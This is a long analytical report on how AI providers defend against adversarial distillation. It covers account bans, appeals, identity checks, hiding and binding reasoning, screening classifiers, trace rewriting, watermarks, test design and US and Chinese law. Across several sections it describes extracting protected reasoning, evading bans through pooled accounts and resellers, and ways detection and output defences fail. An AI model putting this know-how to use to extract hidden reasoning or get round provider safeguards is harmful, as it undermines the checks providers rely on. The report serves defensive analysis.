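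Monitoring also helps a provider decide whom to verify. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million customers sign up and 3% of honest ones fail an identity check or abandon it. Checking everyone would turn away up to 30,000 honest people, while checking only the 20,000 whose use looks unusual would turn away at most 600. This is why a fairly weak signal can justify asking for a document when it would not justify a ban.

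### Suspension and its limits

A provider can restrict an account without closing it. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic sets tighter usage limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after their attacks began, according to 许. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, often a whole network at once. Google DeepMind has also been banning suspicious accounts, two people familiar with its internal discussions told The Information, whose story is summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026).

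These totals are hard to interpret without the size of the pools. If a pool stays at 15,000 accounts and the provider closes 10,000 a week, the average account lasts a week and a half. At the prices used above, each exchange costs the distiller about a cent. To cut the average life to two hours, the provider would have to close 1.26 million accounts a week.

Closing "some" accounts within two hours could mean closing most of them or only a handful. The two hours also run from the start of the attack, so an account could have been open for months beforehand. The number of exchanges that a typical banned account completed would be more useful. Anthropic's reported fall of 90–99% in the data that distillers collect is closer to a useful measure, but 许 describes bans as one of several defences that contributed to the fall, so bans alone may have achieved much less.

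Closing a whole network at once stops the operator from moving its traffic to the remaining accounts, but the provider may have to wait until it has traced them all. Suppose a pool has 5,000 accounts that each make 200 exchanges a day, and the provider has identified 500 of them. If it waited three days to trace the rest, the operator would get another 3 million exchanges. If it banned the 500 immediately and then needed ten more days to find the others, the operator would get 9 million. Waiting is worthwhile only if investigators can trace the pool in those three days, and it would be a poor choice if the accounts were extracting something dangerous.

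The accounts must also share more than a university's network address or a popular piece of software. Otherwise, a provider could ban everyone in a hall of residence because one student resold access.

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillers' systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. If distillation traffic stops on a provider's own API after a ban, the provider should therefore check with its cloud partners before concluding that the ban worked. Anthropic has made it harder for distillers to continue saved transcripts from a new account. On some recent models, only the account that created a block of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can reuse that block.

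Closing accounts also costs the provider money, because many distillers pay for their use. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by refusing distillers' traffic. At $25 per million, a trillion output tokens would bring in $25 million, though much of the traffic was presumably cheaper input. The provider therefore has a financial reason to delay closures, and an outside assessor should ask whether the people who decide on bans also have to meet sales targets.

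### Mistakes and appeals

The November bans show how little a customer may know about a closure. Users told 机器之心 that some accounts had disappeared without an email. Many had shared a subscription, resold credit or run a relay, but others said they had done none of these things, and one said they had only used the free version to read academic papers. OpenAI had made no public statement about the bans, so it was unclear what caused them or how many were mistakes. People who broke the rules have a reason to deny it, but some of the denials may well be true.

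OpenAI customers usually appeal a ban through a link in the email that announces it, so a customer who never gets the email can't appeal this way. In one case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then apologised and restored the account after 11 days. A freelancer with a deadline could lose a client in that time. Anthropic has an appeal form, and its safeguards team investigates the cases.

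Suppose a provider closes 20,000 accounts a week and 2% of those closures are mistakes. That is 400 wrongly closed accounts a week, or more than 20,000 a year. Counting successful appeals would understate the number of mistakes, because some people will open an account elsewhere instead of pursuing an appeal. The provider would learn more by having staff who did not make the original decisions review a random sample of closures.

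In a fair process, the provider would tell customers which rule it thinks they broke and the date by which they will get an answer, and a person would review the case. The provider can give a reason without revealing how it detected the activity. For example, "Several people appear to share this account" gives an honest customer enough to respond to.

Customers who lost accounts in November also lost saved prompts, half-finished projects and material they owed to clients. The provider could let everyone it bans download everything in their account, but that would give distillers the outputs they were collecting. It could instead return customers' own files and prompts immediately and release the model's replies after a successful appeal.

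### Privacy, exclusion and displacement

Some Claude users worried that Anthropic would store their identity data and use it for other purposes, TechRadar reported. An identity check can link a person's legal name to what they have told a chatbot about their health, marriage or politics. Anthropic says that it does not train models on the identity data, and that its verification partner, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can still view the records when needed, such as for an appeal, and both companies may have to respond to valid legal demands. Storing the images with Persona reduces what someone could steal from Anthropic, but Persona could also be breached.

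The objection is strongest against checking every customer, since providers have little reason to ask someone who uses a chatbot lightly for a passport. They can reasonably ask a company that wants to send millions of requests to identify itself, and business checks also reveal less about people's private lives.

Verification also excludes people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic does not accept digital driving licences or temporary paper IDs, and a customer may need a phone with a camera. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a Chinese citizen living in London whose only photo ID was a Chinese passport could have failed, although OpenAI supports its API in Britain. A developer called ryanlldridge sent OpenAI a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID, and then found that their organisation could not try again. Anthropic gives customers several attempts and a help form if they all fail.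 Allowing another attempt makes forgery a little easier, but that seems better than shutting out a real business over a bad photograph.

People who can't get access directly may turn to transfer stations, as some researchers have. Stricter checks could therefore bring resellers more customers, and the provider would learn less about those customers than if it served them directly. Easier payment and quick appeals would bring some of these customers back in countries the provider supports. These measures wouldn't help in China, where Anthropic's terms don't permit access, so Anthropic has to accept that its regional policy will send some people to resellers.

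Distillers may also move to another provider. 许 reports Anthropic's warning that they will turn to less protected models unless other companies adopt similar defences. By December, according to AIAIAI.FYI, Chinese developers were targeting Google's newest Gemini models after Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their controls. The timing is consistent with distillers switching providers because of the controls, but Google had also just released two very strong models, which would have attracted them anyway. Even if distillers do switch, Anthropic still has reason to act, because blocking them keeps its own outputs from a competitor. However, a fall in one company's traffic does not show that distillation has fallen overall.

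## Limiting what the outputs can teach

Even if a provider closes accounts quickly, a distiller will collect some outputs before each closure and may buy others from a transfer station. Providers have therefore begun to alter their outputs so that a student model learns less from them or carries a mark of where they came from. Each of these defences assumes something about what distillers want and how they will use the outputs, and several have failed in tests that changed those assumptions.

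### Hiding and summarising the reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually give customers the full answer but only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. This defence assumes that the reasoning teaches a student model much more than the answer does, and that a summary leaves out most of what is useful.

The first assumption holds only for some tasks. When Jiang removed the reasoning from a teacher model's answers, the student model did much worse at mathematics but not at programming. Hiding the reasoning also does little to stop a distiller who wants grades, practice problems or cleaned data, because the visible reply contains them.

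The evidence on summaries is mixed. Anthropic's student model solved fewer programming problems when trained on summaries than when trained on full reasoning. But Javaheri and colleagues found that the advantage of full reasoning can disappear with further training. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on approximate reasoning rebuilt from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. On hard mathematics problems, it did about as well as a model trained on the full traces. In a similar experiment with an open teacher model, the student trained on summaries was behind after imitation and caught up only after reinforcement learning.

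In OpenAI's experiments, by contrast, students trained on exact traces kept their advantage after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Both findings may be right, because OpenAI's students learned coding and defensive security instead of mathematics, and more reinforcement learning might have closed the gap. Summaries probably make distillation somewhat harder, if only by requiring extra processing and training, but a provider shouldn't count on them making it much harder.

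Hiding a model's reasoning deprives honest customers of a record of what their software did. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the blogger patrick (2026) describes looking for Claude's reasoning in the logs on his computer and finding only a 600-character encrypted signature. Getting the full reasoning required an enterprise agreement. O'Shei objects that users pay for these tokens, and that the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. If a coding agent deletes the wrong database, its owner can see the commands it ran but may not find out why. Giving verified businesses the full reasoning solves this for some customers, but it also makes their accounts more valuable to thieves.

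These measures don't help if outsiders can extract the hidden text. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they could recover protected reasoning from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models.

### Tying reasoning to its model, customer and conversation

A model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning, so the provider can return it to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software sends it back with the next request. Binding the encrypted reasoning limits where it will work.

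Anthropic's version, called preserved thinking, checks whether the current model may read the reasoning and whether everything before the reasoning is unchanged, including the developer's instructions, the list of tools and the earlier messages. Each model can read its own reasoning and that of a fixed list of other models. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Opus 5, but Opus 5 can't read Fable 5.1's. If anything before the reasoning has changed, the API either rejects the request or drops the reasoning, whichever the developer has chosen.

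Anthropic has also tied reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the organisation that requested it, according to 许. O'Shei reports that if someone edits an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that came after it.

Binding works only if a distiller needs to use the reasoning outside its original setting. It does not prevent someone from asking the model for its reasoning within the same conversation, or from training on the answers and summaries.

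However, it forces some developers to rewrite working software. If a coding assistant updates the current time in its standing instructions with every request, the instructions in the second request won't match those in the first, so the API rejects the request or the model loses its earlier reasoning. The developer can fix this by leaving the instructions unchanged and putting the time in a new message at the end. Software that shortens old results to save tokens, or adds tools halfway through a session, may also need changes. Anthropic says nothing changes for people who use Claude Code or its chat app, or for developers whose software only adds to the end of a conversation.

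Developers with older API accounts can easily miss the problem because the second check is off by default on those accounts. They may see no errors while their customers with newer accounts do. Anthropic offers an optional setting that flags the affected reasoning on older accounts without withholding it from the model.

The first check applies to every account and affects products that switch between models to save money. If a product sends an easy step to an older, cheaper model, that model works without Fable 5.1's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't charge for the dropped reasoning, and Fable 5.1 can read it again when the conversation returns to it.

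### Screening requests

A provider can also try to recognise and block requests for hidden reasoning. 许 reports that Anthropic does this with a two-stage classifier, a program that sorts requests into allowed and suspicious ones. It blocks fewer than 0.1% of innocent requests. The classifier runs on Anthropic's main commercial models, including Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

Using two stages can reduce both compute and mistakes. Anthropic describes this design in a different safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers++. A probe of Claude's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The two together add about 1% to compute. If the first stage flags 2% of innocent requests and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.1%, and the second stage runs on only about one request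 in 50.

If extraction is rare, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can mean that many of the blocked requests are innocent. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches them all. A million requests would include 1,000 attempts and 999,000 innocent requests, of which the classifier would block 999. About half of all blocked requests would therefore be innocent.

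| Extraction attempts per million requests | Attempts blocked | Innocent requests blocked | Innocent share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | About 1,000 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | About 1,000 | 99% |

If the classifier caught only half the attempts in the second row, two thirds of the blocked requests would be innocent. Anthropic's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, so its real figures may be better than these. The innocent share would also rise if the defence drove distillers away, even if the classifier stayed just as accurate. A provider should therefore track both that share and the number of innocent requests it blocks.

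A single block is enough evidence to refuse one request, but far too weak to justify closing an account. If mistakes fell at random, a coding agent that made 1,000 requests a day would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block every day. The mistakes probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a teacher who wants every step of a proof or a researcher who studies how models reason. Anthropic tightens the usage limits of accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, so it could penalise these customers by mistake. To avoid this, it would need to measure false positives for each kind of customer as well as the overall average.

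Some innocent customers also pay for requests that Anthropic blocks. According to 许, Anthropic has again charged since 24 September 2026 for requests stopped by any safeguard with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At $5 per million input tokens, a blocked 10,000-token prompt would cost 5 cents, so the 999 innocent requests in the example would cost their senders about $50 in total. That is little enough for Anthropic to refund anyone who successfully disputed a block. But the charges accumulate for a distiller who needs hundreds of attempts for each success.

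Screening for a dangerous subject is easier to justify than screening for reasoning in general. Javaheri and colleagues point to the safeguards that stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions. Those safeguards reportedly defeated Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills. Few customers need those answers, so blocking them would inconvenience fewer people than withholding the steps of a mathematical proof.

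OpenAI also screens outputs. O'Shei reports that the company's classifiers check the text a model writes into commands for outside tools, in case it contains protected reasoning.

### The results that Anthropic and OpenAI report

The 90–99% fall that Anthropic reported in October 2026 was in the amount of reasoning that distillers extract. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower". The estimate therefore provides little evidence about distillers who collect only answers, grades or code.

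The two ends of the range would also leave distillers with very different amounts of data. If they had been extracting 100 billion reasoning tokens a month, a 90% fall would leave 10 billion. At that rate, they would need about 19 days to collect as many tokens as DeepSeek's R1 had in its fine-tuning set, an estimated 6.4 billion. A 99% fall would leave 1 billion a month, and collecting the same number would take more than six months. Without the starting figure, an outsider can't tell which case is closer to Anthropic's.

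This is Anthropic's own estimate, and it can include only the extraction Anthropic knows about. If a distiller had found a method that Anthropic's systems could not recognise, the measured total would fall while the real one might not. The defences had also not yet faced a sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round them. Even a defence that a determined laboratory could eventually beat would probably produce a large drop in the first weeks, because the old methods stop working before anyone has developed new ones.

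In September 2026, when OpenAI described the campaign it had linked to Moonshot, it said it was strengthening its defences. In November it gave details in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which sets out a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI also tested how often attackers could extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), the average success rate in these internal tests was 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

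If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have needed about two attempts for each success against the first model and about 500 against the second. At 5 cents an attempt, the cost of each success would have risen from 9 cents to $25. However, extraction still worked in more than half the tests on the first model, which OpenAI released in the same month as it disclosed the campaign.

An average can hide a serious weakness, though. If OpenAI had tried 100 methods equally often, and one worked 20% of the time while the others never did, the average would still be 0.2%. A distiller would use the method that worked. An outside assessor would learn more from the best method's success rate than from the average, and more from a test by people free to invent new methods after studying the defences.

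### Making reasoning traces harder to learn from

A provider that shows customers its model's reasoning could try to make the text readable but bad for training. One well-known method, antidistillation sampling, makes the teacher favour tokens that would make a stand-in student worse if it trained on them. The method assumes that the distiller's student will respond in the same way.

The method also makes the teacher less accurate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical trade-off in which the student's accuracy falls by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Few customers would pay for a model that had lost that much accuracy.

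In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this trade-off by leaving the teacher alone and having a second language model rewrite its reasoning afterwards. They wanted a rewriting method that met two conditions:

A(student trained on original traces) − A(student trained on rewritten traces) > δ

A(teacher with original traces) − A(teacher with rewritten traces) ≤ ε

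Here A is accuracy on a set of test questions, δ is a large number and ε is a small one, so the student should lose a lot of accuracy and the teacher almost none. Ma and colleagues had another model propose instructions for rewriting the text, tested them on stand-in students and used the scores to produce better instructions. They also tried changing the text mathematically, in the direction that would most harm a student's training.

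Rewriting by instruction reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more, perhaps because they learned the damaged reasoning more thoroughly. That is encouraging for providers, since a serious distiller would start with a strong model. But Libon and colleagues note that the test, like most in this field, assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on the replies without filtering them.

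The method would also have less text to rewrite at a provider that already hides its models' reasoning. And a customer who read a rewritten trace to find out why a model made a mistake would see a plausible account that the provider had deliberately changed.

Simpler changes have been much less effective. Jiang tested nine defences on three benchmarks, including paraphrasing answers at three strengths, cutting them off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and replacing some with wrong ones. Only removing the working from mathematics answers had a large effect, reducing the student's score to 46% of its score without a defence. In the other 26 combinations of defence and benchmark, the student's score was between 93% and 103% of its undefended score. With the heaviest paraphrasing, the student scored 69.4% on mathematics, slightly better than the 67.8% without any defence.

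The damage a defence does to a student may not last. Javaheri and colleagues trained very small students, with 0.5 billion parameters, on traces altered by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three students did worse than one trained on normal traces. After reinforcement learning, however, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up, and did better than they would have without distillation. Only the strongest setting, which ruined the teacher's performance, had a lasting effect.

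This is probably because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, however the student model first learned to produce them. A student that has learned both useful methods and flawed ones can therefore lose the flawed ones and keep the rest. The experiments show that a weak defence can look strong if testing stops after imitation. They covered only mathematics and small models, so they don't prove that every rewriting method would fail against a frontier laboratory.

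Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a provider is unlikely to stop distillation by changing one reply at a time, because whatever helps an honest customer understand an answer also helps a student model learn from it. They recommend developing defences that examine many related requests together and act while a campaign is under way. Such defences could also catch distillers who use a model to grade answers. However, the related requests may come from thousands of accounts, which also makes campaigns difficult to detect.

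### Watermarks that reveal a student's origin

A student model trained on watermarked outputs can pick up the watermark, and the provider can later test the model for it. The watermark does not make the outputs harder to learn from. Detection works only if the distiller trains on enough marked text, the watermark survives any filtering, and the provider can query the finished model.

Ma and colleagues built watermarks from a trigger and a target. For example, their rewritten traces might repeatedly pair a rare phrase (the trigger) with an invented label (the target). An investigator would then give a suspected student model the phrase and see whether it answered with the label. Ma and colleagues detected these watermarks reliably with only a few questions and had essentially no false alarms. Many older watermarks rely instead on slight changes in how often a model uses particular tokens,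 which can also occur by chance.

False alarms matter because investigators may test many models. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of innocent models, checking 1,000 innocent models would produce about ten false accusations. A provider can reduce the risk by using several watermarks. For example, if a provider used five, and an innocent model had an independent one-in-20 chance of producing each watermark's target, it would produce all five only about once in 3.2 million tests.

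The distiller can try to remove a watermark by rephrasing the collected text, which Javaheri and colleagues point out often erases subtle patterns. A link between a phrase and a label may survive rephrasing better than a pattern in the choice of tokens, but a distiller who discovered the pair could delete every example of it. A provider that uses a watermark to support a public accusation may have to reveal it, so it would be wise to keep others in reserve.

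A positive test also shows only that the teacher's text reached the student. The student's developer may have collected it deliberately, bought it in a mixed dataset or trained on the outputs of another model that had copied the teacher. A provider could narrow down the source by giving different groups of accounts different watermarks. If a student carried the watermark used for one station's pool of accounts, the most likely source would be that station or one of its customers.

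Watermarks do little harm to honest customers if the answers stay correct. A false label would be a nuisance if it ended up in their own documents, so the trigger should be something they are very unlikely to need.

### Altering replies to suspects

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to subtly alter the replies they send to suspected distillers. One advantage over closing the accounts is that an operator who doesn't notice the changes may spend weeks collecting material that damages the student model, whereas a banned operator knows to open new accounts.

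Altering replies to suspected distillers could harm honest customers. Even a fairly accurate warning sign can flag more than twice as many honest customers as distillers, as in the earlier example of a million accounts. An engineer might then get a slightly wrong load calculation, or a programmer might get code with a hidden flaw. Customers who were refused could look elsewhere or appeal, but those whose replies were secretly altered wouldn't know to do either.

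Putting faults in an account's outputs can harm ordinary users even when the provider has correctly identified the account as a distiller's. One pooled account may carry requests from a distiller and from twenty ordinary programmers who bought access from the same reseller. Many of these programmers broke the provider's rules, but that doesn't justify putting faults in their software, which other people may rely on.

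The benefit may also be small. Jiang replaced up to 30% of a teacher's answers with plausible wrong ones. At 30%, the student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of ten, but its mathematics and programming scores barely changed. Jiang did not let the distiller check the answers. A real distiller could discard wrong answers to mathematics problems, or code that failed its tests. Wrong answers would do the most damage in subjects where they are hard to check, but honest customers are also least likely to notice them there.

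Changes to outputs are much easier to defend if they leave the answer correct. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation without degrading legitimate customers' experience. Libon and colleagues describe an earlier measure, revealed by a leak of Claude Code's source code. The API silently added fake tool definitions to the instructions for some sessions. The definitions could contaminate a distiller's records without changing the facts in an answer, provided the model did not try to use the fake tools.

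A provider could sensibly shorten explanations, withhold the reasoning or add a watermark while it investigates a suspect account. It should not send false answers, even if it strongly suspects the account. Evidence good enough to justify deceiving a customer about a calculation would also justify refusing the request or closing the account, and the customer can contest either decision.

### What a fair test must include

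Libon and colleagues argue that you must state what the distiller can do before you can say whether a defence works. They describe a distiller by the total number of requests it can make (Q), the number of different prompts it has (D), and what the API lets it send and see (P). In their experiments, D was 5,231 school mathematics questions. If Q is also 5,231, the distiller can ask each question once, and a larger Q lets it repeat some.

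They then retested antidistillation sampling under different assumptions. When the distiller cleaned the collected text before training, which required no extra requests, the student did significantly better than in the original evaluation. They also varied a single feature of the API and concluded that changes this small can alter whether a defence is judged effective.

The tests differ in several other ways that affect how far a provider can rely on them.

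| Test | Defence | Student | Subjects | Distiller processed the outputs? | Reinforcement learning afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Trace rewriting | Several types of model | Reasoning problems | No | No |
| Jiang | Nine defences | 7 billion parameters | Mathematics, programming, conversation | No | No |
| Libon and colleagues | Antidistillation sampling | 3 billion | School mathematics | Yes | No |
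| Javaheri and colleagues | Antidistillation sampling | 0.5 billion | Mathematics | No | Yes |
| Javaheri and colleagues | Summaries | 3 billion | Mathematics | Yes | Yes |

A fair test also needs the student's score before any distillation. Suppose a student starts at 60%, reaches 80% with unprotected outputs and 70% with protected ones. Jiang's ratio would be 70 divided by 80, or 0.88, which makes the defence look weak. Yet it removed half of the gain, as this formula shows:

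share of gain kept = (protected score − starting score) / (unprotected score − starting score)

The difference may matter for Jiang's own results, because even the unprotected answers may not have improved the student's mathematics. If they didn't, the defences had no gain to prevent. The paraphrasing results would then be weak evidence that paraphrasing fails, though they are still no evidence that it works.

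The test should also measure the harm to honest customers on the same tasks. Jiang scores the teacher's protected replies as if a customer had received them. For a classifier, the equivalent is the false-positive rate on real traffic, with people checking a sample of the blocked requests. For binding, the measure might be the number of developers whose software stopped working.

Scale is the hardest requirement to meet. Providers have the computing power to distil a frontier model into a large student and then give the student months of reinforcement learning, but no outside researcher does. A provider could have one team defend a model while another, with a realistic budget, tries to train the best possible student from the model's outputs. Outsiders could check the rules and the scores. The defending team should not know in advance which methods the attacking team will use, and the attacking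 team should have time to adapt after its first attempts fail.

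## Using law, government action and shared intelligence

Technical defences make distillation slower and more expensive, but the people behind a campaign can keep trying. Courts and governments can penalise them if they broke a law that can be enforced against them. US law is clearest on stolen API keys and least settled on model outputs.

### Which law covers which act

Anyone who runs a model on a stolen key breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Microsoft relied on this law, among others, when it sued the Storm-2139 group. Wire fraud law covers people who use electronic messages to obtain money or property by lying, so it applies to the use of stolen cards and to many false claims for free credit.

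| Act | US law most likely to apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Using a stolen key or session token | CFAA and fraud law | Finding the thief |
| Paying with stolen cards | Fraud law | Small sums spread over many accounts |
| Opening accounts under false names | Contract, perhaps fraud law | Whether access to a model counts as property |
| Renting out a paid subscription | Contract | A lawsuit costs more than it could recover |
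| Training a rival model through an honest account | Contract | Proving a loss |
| Training on logs bought from a transfer station | Perhaps trade-secret law or interference with contract | The trainer never accepted the terms |
| Tricking a model into revealing hidden reasoning | Contract, perhaps trade-secret law or the CFAA | Little case law |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is much weaker against a customer with a genuine account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to use part of a computer system does not break this law by using that part for a forbidden purpose. A company that registers under its real name, pays in full and trains a competing model on the outputs has therefore probably broken only its contract.

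A formal warning can make continued access unauthorised. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept collecting data after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. A provider that knows which organisation is behind a campaign should therefore send it a similar letter as well as closing its accounts.

A distiller who pays in full under a false name may also have committed fraud. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that using a material lie to win a deal can be fraud even if the liar didn't intend the victim to lose money. The liar must still be trying to obtain money or property, so a court would have to decide whether access to a model counts as property.

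### The limits of a contract claim

A provider that sues for breach of its terms has to show what the breach cost it. If the distiller paid list price, the provider was paid in full for the access, and its real loss comes from facing a stronger competitor. That loss is as hard to measure as the student model's gain from distillation. A court might order the distiller to stop, but it would struggle to set the damages.

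To sue a laboratory that bought logs from a reseller and never accepted the terms, the provider would have to argue that the laboratory knowingly encouraged the reseller to break its contract with the provider.

Copyright law may also override a provider's terms of use. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, the social media company, against the data collector Bright Data, because X was trying to use its terms to control the copying of posts it didn't own. A distiller could make the same argument about a model's answers. The provider could reply that it is enforcing a promise about how customers use its service, not claiming a right to stop copying. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubted that many such restrictions would survive in court.

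### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright itself probably won't help a provider. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an appeals court in Washington held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded that year that writing a prompt doesn't usually make someone the author of the reply. Even if copyright did protect a reply, Anthropic's commercial terms give customers the rights to their outputs.

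Chinese law could be worse for providers. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court awarded copyright in an AI-generated image to the man who had written the prompts. If a court applied that approach to a distilled dataset, the distiller could own the copyright.

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. Answers that any customer can get are not secret, but a model's hidden reasoning is much more likely to qualify because providers encrypt or summarise it. The provider must also show that the copier used improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A distiller would argue that it had only reverse-engineered a product by studying its answers, while the provider would argue that using false accounts was misrepresentation.

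Two cases suggest how a court might approach this. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that using a bot to collect insurance quotes in bulk could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. In 2025 OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued its rival Pathway, alleging that Pathway had used false credentials and crafted prompts to extract its model's hidden instructions. A court can compare those instructions with a copy, but a skill is harder to trace. 虎嗅网's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026) notes that it is hard to prove that particular outputs gave a competing model its abilities.

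### Reaching a defendant in China

A US court can seize a website or freeze money in the United States, but Chinese courts rarely enforce American civil judgments. How much a lawsuit can achieve therefore depends heavily on how much business the defendant does in the United States. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court held that US trade-secret law could apply to a Chinese radio maker's worldwide sales because part of the wrongdoing took place in the United States. Hytera had American sales to lose, whereas a laboratory that earns its money in China and gives away its model weights has much less at risk in the United States.

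A provider could sue in China instead. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a finding of unfair competition against a company that had used the structure and parameters of a rival's image-effects model. However, distillation doesn't copy parameters, and Anthropic would have to show harm in a market it has chosen not to enter.

### What the US government has done

On 23 April 2026 the White House science office issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the administration to share information with US AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these measures imposes a penalty. In July a senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses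 Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of October 2026 the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List over distillation. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive controlled US goods and technology. In November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to list such developers. Listing might have little effect, since Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military, and Anthropic says Zhipu ran distillation campaigns in 2026.

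The main proposal in Congress is a House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). It would give the government 180 days to identify foreign organisations that extract capabilities from closed US models, and the organisations that supply them with accounts. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, a committee would vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their US assets.

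The bill may not shut down every transfer station. In the version introduced in April, the public list covers those who "conducted or directed" an attack, so a station that only sold the access might not appear on it, though it could still face asset freezes or placement on the Entity List. The Entity List vote covers only conduct identified after the first assessment, which would leave out many campaigns that companies have already disclosed. The definition of account suppliers includes only foreign ones, so it would not cover a reseller in Texas.

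The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, and estimates that it would cost $35 million through 2031. 虎嗅网 reported in July that the whole House had passed it. That looks like a mistake, because nearly three weeks later 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, described only committee approval, and Hansen was still calling for the bill's passage in November.

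The bill could still become law as part of a larger one. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, its sponsor, Huizenga, offered it as an addition to another bill, and Just Security thought it might be added to the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report of 8 December, lists three chip-export bills in the defence bill but does not mention this one.

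| Measure | What it would do or does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Promises shared information and best practices | White House policy since April |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Creates a public list and allows sanctions | Approved by a House committee; no sign of enactment |
| Bill on NIST guidance | Has the US standards agency advise companies on distillation | Proposed in October |
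| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Lets AI developers share more threat information | Introduced |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets Commerce license remote access to controlled technology | Passed by the House in January; awaiting the Senate |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | Tighten exports of chips and chipmaking machines | In the defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass |
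| Commerce rule on overseas data centres | Requires licences for chips that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Commerce order on Mythos and Fable | Required a licence to give foreigners access | Withdrawn on 30 June |

### Whether model access is an export

The November rule controls chips and does not require a licence to sell tokens. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule applies above 12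 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 units each.

The same rule removed the export classification that the Biden administration created for AI model weights in January 2025. After that change and the withdrawal of the order on Mythos and Fable, a US provider's main reason to refuse a Chinese customer is usually its own policy, unless that customer is under sanctions.

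The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license remote access to chips as well as physical shipments. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Whether an API request counts as remote access to the chip that processes it would depend on the final text and on how the department applied it.

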